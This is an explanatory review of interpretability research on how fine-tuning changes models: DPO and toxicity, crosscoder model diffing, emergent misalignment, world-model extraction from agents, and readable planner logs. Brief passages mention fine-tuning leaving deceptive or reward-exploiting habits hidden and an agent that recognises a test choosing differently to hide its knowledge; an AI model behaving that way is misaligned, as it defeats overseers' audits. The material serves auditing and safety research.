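Lee and colleagues returned the tuned model to its original level of toxicity without retraining it, which confirmed that the model had learned to avoid producing toxic text but could still produce it. This eases the concern that fine-tuning destroys knowledge, but it also raises doubts about relying on fine-tuning for safety.

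They suspect that DPO's built-in KL penalty caused the change to spread so thinly. In earlier experiments on synthetic tasks without such a penalty, fine-tuning instead added compact "wrappers" in the late layers. If they are right, recipes that drop the penalty might leave a different pattern, perhaps one that is easier to find.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later repeated the work on GPT-2 medium and three newer models of 2 to 8 billion parameters in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They agreed that the weights barely move but disputed how much the toxic neurons matter. In each model before DPO, they set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their average activations after DPO and left the rest alone. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

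The rest of the effect came from small changes across all the MLP neurons. In each model, slightly more than half of the neurons moved the hidden state away from toxicity compared with before DPO, and the others moved it towards toxicity. If 55 out of 100 neurons each push one unit away from toxicity and 45 push one unit towards it, the net change is only ten units, and no single neuron accounts for it. Some of the neurons that reduced toxicity did so by promoting its opposite, and DPO made them more active.

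Yang and colleagues transferred the activations of every neuron that had shifted away from toxicity. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and nearly as much in the other two. But they had chosen those neurons because they shifted in that direction, and the group included more than half of each model's MLP neurons, so the result confirms where the effect comes from but doesn't make it much easier to understand.

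DPO barely changed Llama's weights, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Its average log loss on Wikipedia text rose from 1.94 to 2.69, so its perplexity roughly doubled.

A researcher who understands a structure in the base model can probably find it again in the fine-tuned model. But the change that fine-tuning made, which a developer would most like to inspect, is spread across the whole network.

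### One dictionary for two models

The methods covered so far require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. Model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after fine-tuning, doesn't always require this. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic, introduced one tool for model diffing, the crosscoder.

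A crosscoder builds on the sparse autoencoder. Networks seem to represent many more concepts than there are numbers in their hidden states, so each number usually helps represent several concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and represents each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Because only a few latents are active at once, each one often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

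A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models. It reads the hidden states of both models on the same text and calculates an activation $f_j$ for each latent *j*, which is zero for most latents. It then uses the same activations to reconstruct both hidden states:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}$$

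Every latent thus has two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the *b* terms are constants. The original training loss adds the squared errors of the two reconstructions to a charge for using latents:

$$L=\|h^{\text{base}}-\hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2+\|h^{\text{chat}}-\hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2+\mu\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The bars $\|\cdot\|$ stand for the length of a direction, and μ sets the size of the penalty. If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base direction is useless, so the penalty should shrink it to zero. Comparing the two lengths should therefore show whether a latent's concept is in both models, only the base model, or only the chat model.

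Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models and those specific to each, which numbered only four to five thousand per model. Nearly all the shared latents pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand did not, which may mean that fine-tuning had put an existing concept to a new use. Some of the latents specific to the base model represented conversations in which the assistant behaved in ways that Claude's training discourages.

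These numbers suggest that fine-tuning leaves more than 98% of the dictionary in place. However, the note presents them as preliminary, and most of the latents that belonged to only one model had no obvious meaning. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported the related problem that latents exclusive to one model tended to be active on a lot of text and to mix several meanings.

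### Latents that only looked new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the training loss caused much of the difficulty in identifying what fine-tuning changed. They trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It produced 3,176 latents that looked unique to the chat model, but most were also present in the base model.

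The penalty for using latents can produce this error in two ways, one of which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty weight μ is 0.8. For one latent on one text, each model's contribution *y* is trained to minimise $(c-y)^2+0.8y$, where *c* is the concept's true strength in that model. The minimum is at $y=c-0.4$, or at zero if that is negative. The chat contribution becomes 0.6 and the base contribution becomes zero, so the concept looks new even though the base model already had it.

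The other error, latent decoupling, happens because the loss penalizes the two directions separately. A shared latent gets exactly the same penalty as a pair of latents that are active on the same texts, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction. Since the loss doesn't favor the shared latent, the crosscoder may split a single concept into two latents, making it look as if fine-tuning removed one concept and added another. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which the base direction of one latent pointed exactly the same way as the chat direction of the other.

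To detect both errors, they tested how well each apparently new latent could explain the base model's hidden states. They looked for the multiple of the latent that fits best:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\|^2$$

They calculated $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divided the first number by the second. A ratio near zero means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. In the example above, the ratio would be 0.3. Applying the same test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its leftover error shows which of the two problems is the cause.

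They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active latents across a batch of text, about 100 per position on average, and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so short directions no longer shrink to nothing. Splitting a concept into two latents now wastes some of the limited number that can be active. With this rule, most of the latents that looked unique to the chat model passed the test.

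The Claude 3 Sonnet counts came from the older loss, so they probably include concepts that only looked new. This may also explain why so many of those latents were hard to interpret. In the older kind of crosscoder for Gemma, the latents most affected by the two errors were also the hardest to interpret.

### What chat training adds

Many of the remaining latents correspond to situations that an assistant has to handle but a predictor of web pages rarely does. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation was 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Others respond when the user states something false, leaves out necessary information, makes a joke or asks for an answer of a certain length. Several relate to refusal, each with its own trigger, such as requests for harmful instructions or remarks based on stereotypes.

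Minder and colleagues tested whether these latents matter by adding them to the base model's hidden states and passing the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of the chat model. Over the first few tokens of a reply, adding the half of the selected latents that looked most specific to the chat model removed 50% of the divergence, while adding the other half removed 6%.

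About 40% of the latents specific to the chat model were active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. When the researchers copied the chat model's hidden states at those markers only, the hybrid came at least as close to the chat model as it did with the best half of the latents. Much of the model's assistant-like behaviour therefore seems to depend on recognising where a turn begins. This fits the earlier observation that a base model also becomes much more predictable once its answer starts with words typical of an assistant.

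Adding every latent in the dictionary removed 78% of the divergence over the first few tokens but only 59% over full replies. Minder and colleagues then transferred the part of the chat model's hidden states that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Over full replies, this removed slightly more of the divergence than transferring the latents did. The reconstruction error therefore held at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the concepts that people could inspect.

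A crosscoder also doesn't show whether a concept is new or an old one that now becomes active in different places. The latent for false statements by the user may be an old concept. Llama's direction for truth existed before fine-tuning and survived it, so Gemma's base model could probably represent false statements too, and chat training may have added only the habit of checking what the user says. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, instead starts with a dictionary for the original model and fine-tunes it along with the model, which should make it easier to follow an existing concept as it changes.

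### Finding small changes

Developers also fine-tune models on narrow subjects, sometimes with broad side effects. For example, a model trained to give risky financial advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. An ordinary crosscoder easily misses the cause because it has to reconstruct the activations of both models with a limited number of latents, and a change that appears in few texts contributes little to the total error.

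Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore train the dictionary on the difference between the models as well as on each model. They reserve 20% of the latents for shared concepts and add a term to the loss that only the other 80% can reduce:

$$L_\Delta=\left\|(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{original}})-(W^{\text{tuned}}-W^{\text{original}})\,z\right\|^2$$

Here *z* lists the activations of those other latents, and each *W* holds their directions for one model. The training text includes the two models' replies to ordinary prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more common in the data.

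Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each with a known change. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned a false fact, one had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. A method counted as successful on a model if at least one of the top three latents had a fitting meaning and changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The best earlier crosscoder succeeded on six, and crosscoders with ordinary BatchTopK succeeded on no more than five.

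A method for finding differences between models might also report some where there are none, so Kassem and colleagues tested theirs on two identical copies of a model. On their scale, 0.5 means that a latent is equally strong in both models, and every value was between 0.492 and 0.506. They also gave a language model the most telling texts and steered replies for each case, without naming the subject of the fine-tuning, and asked it to infer what the training had been for. Its guesses were about as good as those from a method in which an AI agent questions the tuned model interactively, except in the cat case, where the interactive method did better.

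Many of the latents also worked in the model before its narrow fine-tuning. The original model rejected one of the false facts, that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but accepted it when the researchers added the latent's direction to its hidden states. The latents for emergent misalignment likewise caused harmful answers in models without the harmful training.

Kassem and colleagues interpret the misalignment result as a capability the original model already had but did not normally use. That seems plausible for bad advice, since the internet contains plenty of it. It is less convincing for the invented baking rule, because the added direction could carry information about the temperature. In the original model, the cat latent produced more talk about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, so the specific preference for cats seems to have depended on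 other changes in the tuned model.

These experiments provide little evidence about how a base model becomes an assistant, because most of the starting models had already gone through chat training and the narrow fine-tuning that followed was slight in comparison. The researchers also knew what each model had learned when they judged whether a latent matched it, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have that knowledge.

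### Heavier reinforcement learning

Apart from the preliminary work on Claude 3 Sonnet, these studies examined models with at most 9 billion parameters. Most of the training was also fairly light compared with that of current reasoning models, which developers may train at length on rewards from mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks.

Some evidence suggests that old structures also survive heavier training. Reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning does, and replacing a few of a base model's tokens brought it close to a trained model's performance on competition problems. That would be surprising if training had rebuilt most of the network. But long runs without a KL penalty allow larger changes, and if Lee and colleagues are right about the penalty's effect, we can't assume those changes will look like the ones in GPT-2 medium.

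Crosscoders can be useful here, but the training loss affects what they appear to find. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning and for medical knowledge, so a researcher using the older loss could wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning created concepts the base model already had. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders will be most useful when fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total computation, because there should be more new concepts to find. For lighter fine-tuning, they suggest the simpler method of reusing a dictionary trained on the base model. It often works on the tuned model too, so researchers can look for familiar concepts that become active in unfamiliar contexts.

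Minder and colleagues hope that model diffing will reveal whether long training on rewards has taught a model to exploit its reward or deceive people. For that purpose, missing a latent is worse than finding a spurious one, because researchers can test a spurious latent and discard it, but a deceptive habit left in the reconstruction error would not appear in the dictionary.

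## Do model-free agents learn a world model anyway?

A language model can predict text before reinforcement learning begins, so a world model found in the tuned network may be left over from pretraining. Simpler agents that start with no knowledge of their environment give a cleaner test. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that reliably reaches a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions, however it was trained. An observer can work out what the agent learned by studying its choices. For such agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because an agent can always consult the world itself.

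### What the proof assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. An action's outcome may be random, but the probabilities don't change over time. The agent always sees the true state and can reach any state from any other.

The agent receives a goal and picks actions without randomness. A goal consists of one or more lists of sub-goals, and the agent achieves it by completing any one list in order. For example, a robot might be told to either repair a machine or find an engineer and then report the fault, so it has to judge which option is more likely to work. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest list.

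The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to a certain depth, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must succeed at least 40% of the time.

### Extracting the model with either-or questions

Suppose pressing a button opens a gate 70% of the time, and an observer wants to work out this number from the agent's behaviour alone. The observer gives the agent a choice of two goals. The agent can step left, and succeed if the gate opens on at most *k* of its next 25 presses, or step right, and succeed if the gate opens on more than *k*. The first step doesn't affect the odds, so it only reveals which goal the agent is pursuing.

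The observer repeats the question with increasing values of *k*. At *k* = 17, the gate has a 51% chance of opening more than 17 times, so a perfect agent steps right. At *k* = 18, it has a 66% chance of opening at most 18 times, so the agent steps left. The observer subtracts a half from 18, the value at which the agent switched, and divides by the 25 presses to get 0.70.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 could pick the less likely goal if it was at least half as likely as the other. It would switch at 17, 18 or 19, giving an estimate between 0.66 and 0.74. The observer can recover a complete model of the environment by asking such questions about every state, action and outcome.

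Richens and colleagues prove a limit on the error that holds for any environment and agent meeting their assumptions:

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here *P* is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and $\hat P$ is the observer's estimate. The agent's failure rate is δ, and *n* is the greatest goal depth at which that rate holds. Each button press takes two sub-goals, one for returning and pressing, and one for the result, so 25 presses plus the first step make a goal of depth 51.

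If *P* is 0.5 and the agent never does worse than the best possible agent, the error for goals of depth 51 is at most 0.10. With a failure rate of 0.5, it is at most about 0.14. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must have learned the probability to within 0.10 if that rate holds for goals of depth 501.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an action causes an accident 1% of the time, the error limit at depth 51 is 0.02 even for a perfect agent, so an estimate of zero is well within it. The agent may therefore have learned nothing about the accident, which could be the event a safety auditor wants to know about.

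Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the extraction method on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With questions of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the proof's assumptions, but the method still worked. However, the agents were model-based by design, learning an explicit model and planning with it, though the extraction method used only their actions. The experiment therefore supports the extraction method, but it doesn't test whether model-free training produces a world model.

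### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

A companion theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the state that follows their next action. Nothing about the probabilities can be extracted from such an agent, even if it always makes the best choice. For example, if every available action opens the gate with the same probability, any choice is optimal whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so the agent can choose perfectly without knowing it.

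This limits what the main theorem implies about chatbots. RLHF often rewards a single reply to a single message. If we treat the whole reply as one action and the person's reaction as the next state, the model has to produce the reply people will like best, but it can do that without representing how likely each reaction is. An agent that spends hours on a programming task is closer to the kind the theorem covers.

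### Randomness and missing information

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and environments that they can't fully observe. Random choice makes extraction harder, because an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 or more can answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, which reveals nothing. The new proof therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. Its guarantee is also weaker, with a maximum error of 0.18 instead of 0.10 for *P* = 0.5, 25 attempts and no failures.

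Cifuentes also found simpler questions that work for deterministic agents. For example, the agent might choose between getting an outcome once and avoiding it several times in a row. If the outcome has a 30% probability, the chance of avoiding it three times in a row is 34%, so a perfect agent chooses to avoid it. The chance of avoiding it four times in a row is 24%, so the agent instead tries to get it once. From these two choices, an observer can infer that the probability is between 28% and 32%. An observer can therefore extract a model even from an agent that can't handle every complicated goal.

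The result for partial observation holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. After its first choice, the agent can act at random and will eventually complete all the attempts without knowing it. It only has to know which of the two outcomes is more likely. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. Real tasks usually have time limits and goals that somebody can check, so it is unclear how far the result applies to them.

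### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Some states therefore can't be reached from others, and the theorem doesn't apply. Researchers have to look inside a Sokoban agent to find any world model it has.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent trained by model-free reinforcement learning on 250 million steps of the game. The agent's recurrent network carries its internal activity from one step to the next and performs three rounds of computation before each move. Earlier agents of this type solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute, and they outperformed MuZero, which plans with a learned model. These results suggest planning, but a large collection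 of learned habits might produce them too.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would track, for each square of the grid, the direction from which it will next enter the square, if it ever does, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. They trained linear probes to predict both from the network's activity. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square, but it did far better than a probe that read the square's raw contents. The network had therefore computed much of its future route in advance.

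The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles the network first marked a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before moving, the decoded plans came to match its later actions more closely over those steps, as we would expect if it was using the time to improve its plans.

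To find out whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed puzzles with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. As a control, they added directions from random probes of similar size. These are the percentages of puzzles that the agent then solved by the long route:

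| Layer changed | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Results with random probes varied widely, but the trained probes did much better on average in every case. The decoded plan also changed to the long route, so the intervention seems to have altered the plan and not just the next move. During training, the plans became readable at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computation.

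This shows more than behaviour could, because the researchers found an internal record of the agent's future moves and controlled the agent by editing it. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which the agent replaces a bad route with a better one. The probes also recover less than a full world model, because they show the route the agent currently favours but not the predicted result of every alternative.

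The network's design made the plans unusually easy to find because each part of its activity corresponds to a square on the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Does good play lead to a poorer board model?

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. A list of moves doesn't include the current colour of each disc, so anyone who wants to know the legal moves has to work that out. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained two small language models on such lists, without giving them the rules or the board. They trained one on games of random legal moves and the other on championship games between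 human experts.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. These are the rates at which each model's top choice of move was illegal, and the probes' error rates at the best layer:

| Model | Illegal moves | Linear probe errors | Nonlinear probe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

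Both models had learned a good deal about the board, and changing a network's internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. But the model trained on expert play made more illegal moves, and its representation of the board was harder to read. Some people have concluded that training a network to play well gives it a poorer world model than training it to predict legal moves.

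The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because both models learned only to predict the next move in a record, and neither received a reward for winning. Their training data also differed in size, with about 112,000 championship games against 20 million random ones. The type of game may matter too. Almost any legal move can come next in a random game, so a good predictor has to know all of them, whereas experts choose from a narrower range. To test the effect of reward, researchers could train the second model further to win games and probe it before and after.

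Training on reward will probably still lose some information about the world, because reward doesn't encourage an agent to keep track of anything that never affects its success. For example, a delivery robot that always uses the same three streets can forget the rest of the city. The theorem doesn't rule this out for an agent with only one goal, such as an Othello player, because it covers agents that can pursue many different goals.

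Predictors can have poor world models too. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board.

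Their own tests compare whole sequences of moves. If two games lead to the same position, a model should accept the same continuations for both. If they lead to different positions, it should find continuations that are legal in only one of them. The Othello model trained on random games did well on these tests, and the one trained on championship games did poorly.

Vafa and colleagues also trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The models nearly always predicted a possible turn and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. But the street map implied by their predictions contained impossible streets, including some that passed over others, and the models often failed when forced to take a detour. This is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that an agent can handle a broad set of goals. The taxi models were good at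 ordinary trips, which didn't require an accurate map. These models were trained only to predict, so their failures show that leaving a predictor unchanged doesn't guarantee a coherent world model.

### Containing a model and being readable

Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy contains the information in a world model. They do not claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or that any part of the network stores it separately. The theorem applies as much to a huge table that lists the right action for every goal and history as it does to a neural network, and an observer could extract the same probabilities from the table. But no part of the table predicts anything, and reading its entries one at a time wouldn't explain why any action was right.

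Extraction also becomes impractical as the environment grows. With 20 states and five actions, the observer has to recover 2,000 probabilities, and narrowing each one down takes about five questions if each question halves the range of *k*. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, which would mean more than five billion billion probabilities. The observer also has to name the states in advance, which is easy for a gate that is open or closed but much harder for a conversation or a computer network.

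The method recovers the environment's real probabilities, which an auditor may already know. The agent's mistakes are often more important. Richens and colleagues show that the same questions can recover what the agent believes if its choices are nearly optimal according to its own model. This requires the agent to answer consistently, and an agent that recognised the test might choose differently to hide what it knows.

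Extraction needs only the agent's choices, so unlike probes, it works when a company keeps the weights private. Probes can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, as they did in Sokoban, but researchers have to guess what to look for. In Othello, linear probes for black and white did badly at first. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), later researchers found a linear representation closely related to the board, so part of the difficulty seems to have come from how the first probes described the board.

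Language models differ from the theorem's agents in several ways. If the world is the text itself, the result of adding a token is certain, so there is nothing useful to extract. A transcript also only gets longer, so the model can't return to an earlier state as the proof requires. If the world is a website or a person, the agent sees only part of it, and the probabilities of different outcomes change over time. The theorem is a reason to look for knowledge of consequences inside capable agents, but it doesn't show where in the network that knowledge is. An auditor could still use the method for a few important actions, for example by asking an agent to choose between plans that depend on how often a command deletes the wrong file.

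## What can an observer read in a model-based system?

An auditor can learn what a model-free agent expects to happen only by inferring it from the agent's choices or finding it inside the network. A planner such as WebDreamer predicts the result of each possible click before choosing one, so the auditor can read the prediction in a log. Steiner hoped for this kind of advantage when he wrote that a model-based approach may expose more interpretable structure. But "structure" can mean several things, and a design may provide only some of them.

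### Parts, records and internals

A system has separate parts if a developer can change one without changing the others. In a planner, these parts are the predictor, the objective that scores predicted outcomes, and the search that selects which actions to try. A system keeps readable records if it saves intermediate results, such as rollouts and their scores. Its internals are understandable if people can explain how its networks compute their outputs.

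WebDreamer is built with separate parts and readable records. RAP is too, but its parts are different prompts to the same weights. A developer can therefore rewrite the reward prompt but can't retrain the predictor alone. Best-of-*n* sampling has separate parts for writing and scoring and leaves a list of scored texts, but it doesn't predict what will happen once somebody uses a text. Ordinary RLHF has a separate reward model only during training.

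Whether an observer can read a record also depends on its format. If the predictor passes the planner long lists of numbers, the record is complete, but nobody can read it directly. Developers may also drop the predictions altogether to save computation. According to *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026), several recent robot controllers learn to predict future images along with actions but skip predicting the images when they act.

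None of these designs makes the internals understandable. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* examined two learned simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read the positions of objects and the score from the hidden states, and shifting the hidden states along the probes' directions changed the simulators' predictions. Researchers use the same techniques on fine-tuned language models, so a separate predictor still requires this work. The work might be easier because the network only has to predict, but that is a guess.

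### Should the assistant send the email?

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to send a contract to Anna today. The address book lists two Annas, a colleague and an employee of a rival firm. The assistant can send the contract to the Anna it thinks the manager more likely meant, or ask the manager, who won't answer until tomorrow.

If the assistant is a planner, its log might show a predicted 90% chance that sending the contract now gets it to the colleague today, and a 10% chance that it goes to the rival. The log might also show a prediction that the colleague will get the contract tomorrow if the assistant asks first. The objective gives 10 points for delivery today, 8 for delivery tomorrow and 0 for delivery to the wrong person. Sending now has an expected score of 9 and asking first has 8, so the assistant sends the contract, which goes to the rival.

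The log shows that the predictor foresaw the risk and that the objective had no penalty for a leak. A developer can test this explanation by adding a penalty of *L* points and rerunning the choice with the same predictions. Sending now scores

$$0.9\times 10-0.1\times L$$

which falls below 8 once *L* exceeds 10. With a penalty of 20, sending scores 7, and the assistant asks.

A different log could point to a fault in the forecasts or in the list of options. If the predictor had put the risk of a leak at 1%, sending would score 9.7 even with the penalty of 20. The developer would then check how often past emails with a 1% forecast had led to leaks. If the log didn't list asking as an option, the developer could add it by hand and see whether the assistant chose it.

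*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a planner that also has a safety test people can read. The planner simulates each action and discards any whose predicted course fails the test at any step. It then takes the remaining action with the best predicted result, or defers if none remains. If the test ruled out any action with more than a 5% risk of a leak, the assistant would ask, no matter how heavily the objective weighted speed.

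The paper also shows how to tell whether a predictor is wrong about an action's direct effect or about what follows from it. A program has the predictor forecast what would happen without any action, overwrites whatever the action directly changes, and has the predictor continue from there. In the email case, the program would place the contract in the rival's inbox, and the predictor would only have to forecast the consequences. If its forecasts become much better, it was wrong about the direct effect of sending the email.

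A fine-tuned assistant might simply produce the command to send, with a probability of 97%. This is the probability of the command, which may have little to do with the chance that the right Anna gets the contract. An observer can still investigate, but with different tools:

| Question | Planner | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Did it foresee the leak? | Read the rollout | Ask the model or train a probe |
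| Are its forecasts accurate? | Compare logged forecasts with outcomes | Ask for forecasts, which may differ from those behind its actions |
| Did its priorities cause the choice? | Change the objective and keep the forecasts | Change the prompt or retrain, which may change the forecasts too |
| Did it consider asking? | Read the list of options | Look for it in any written reasoning |
| Why did it put the risk at 10%? | Study the predictor's internals | Study the model's internals |

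Researchers can try to reconstruct the missing parts of a fine-tuned model from outside. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, did this with gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world where the model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and they inferred how much it valued each situation from the moves it made. They then calculated how much value each move lost by the model's own lights:

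$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

Here *q* is the model's estimated belief about the situation *s*, *g* is its inferred value, and $T(s,a)$ is the situation that follows action *a*. In the email case, an assistant that believed the risk was 10% and valued avoiding the leak at 20 points would have a gap of 1 if it sent the contract anyway.

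The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.27 after it had reasoned. But the inferred values predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new situations, where random guessing would get 25%, so some of the gap may come from errors in inferring the model's values. When a planner's objective is written down, its developer can read it instead of inferring it.

### Is a readable world model enough?

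The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that tools for reading and editing everything an advanced AI knows about the world would be enough to align it, even if its plans, habits and values stayed opaque.

The essay first has to show that such an AI will have a world model. It cites a theorem that if a system must act optimally from a limited summary of its training data, the summary has to keep everything in the data that affects the system's decisions. For example, a self-driving car can forget the planes it has seen, but it has to learn that heavy clouds often bring rain. Like the theorem of Richens and colleagues, this one does not establish where the system keeps the information.

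The knowledge also has to be in one place. The essay argues that a planner needs this because anything may turn out to matter to a plan. If an AI plays chess against someone while arguing with them, the argument may distract the opponent, so the AI has to connect what it knows about chess with what it knows about people. The essay admits that the evidence from current models is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. The author suspects that researchers haven't yet recognised the unified world model, or that current systems are too weak to need one. Either could be true, but neither is a reason to expect a unified model in today's systems.

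People also have to recognise what they find. The essay relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that some ways of summarising the world are efficient for any learner, so an AI will arrive at many of the concepts people use. It adds that an AI's other parts must all be able to read its world model, which should keep the format consistent. Researchers who worked out the format could then read everything at once. The author is less confident about reading the simulations an AI runs than its stored concepts, because the AI's habits may steer a simulation in opaque ways. This reservation is serious in the email case, where the observer most needs to read the simulation.

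Finally, people have to be able to use the world model to control what the AI does. They could fine-tune the AI towards a concept they had found in its world model, such as obedience. Or they could keep only the world model, then train a new policy on it or write a search program that uses it. The second approach would turn a trained agent into a model-based system much like the kind Steiner wanted.

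Several commenters doubted that people would understand the concepts. One pointed out that the hypothesis, even if true, covers only concepts that have a natural form, that the AI has learned faithfully and that humans can grasp. Trees and dogs seem likely to meet these conditions. Another commenter argued that a world model may contain several rough matches for one human concept, and that training determines which ones it contains. For example, an email assistant might have a concept that looks like "confidential" but means "marked as confidential". The two would agree on most documents, but the assistant would still send an unmarked confidential contract to a rival. The author accepted that human values might be muddled in this way but expected narrower targets, such as doing what the user means, to be more definite.

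Someone else objected that two agents can understand the world in the same way but want different things. The author replied that knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make an agent want paperclips, and that the plan is to build a new agent that cares about the right concepts. This is a good answer if the developers discard the old policy. If they fine-tune the existing AI instead, its old goals may survive where nobody can read them. Another commenter thought fine-tuning was much less promising than building a new agent.

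Discarding the policy works only if the world model can be cleanly separated from it, so it again matters whether the world model is in one place. A later post, *Research Agenda*, proposes building a world model on its own, without an agent. It concedes that a world model powerful enough to be useful might itself be dangerous, and that the process that builds it must not develop its own aims. The post expresses cautious optimism that an inert world model is possible.

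### How a readable record can mislead

A rollout can be accurate but omit something important. "The message appears in the Sent folder" is a correct prediction for both Annas, and a reader would find nothing wrong with it. The predictors in *Qwen-AgentWorld* use text descriptions of a screen instead of its pixels, so a warning that appears only as a red border may be missing from the rollout.

The rollout may also be false. *Agent vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) describes how a language agent can write a mistaken claim about the state of the world into its context and then base later decisions on it. An observer who reads the rollout learns what the system predicted but has to check separately whether the prediction was right.

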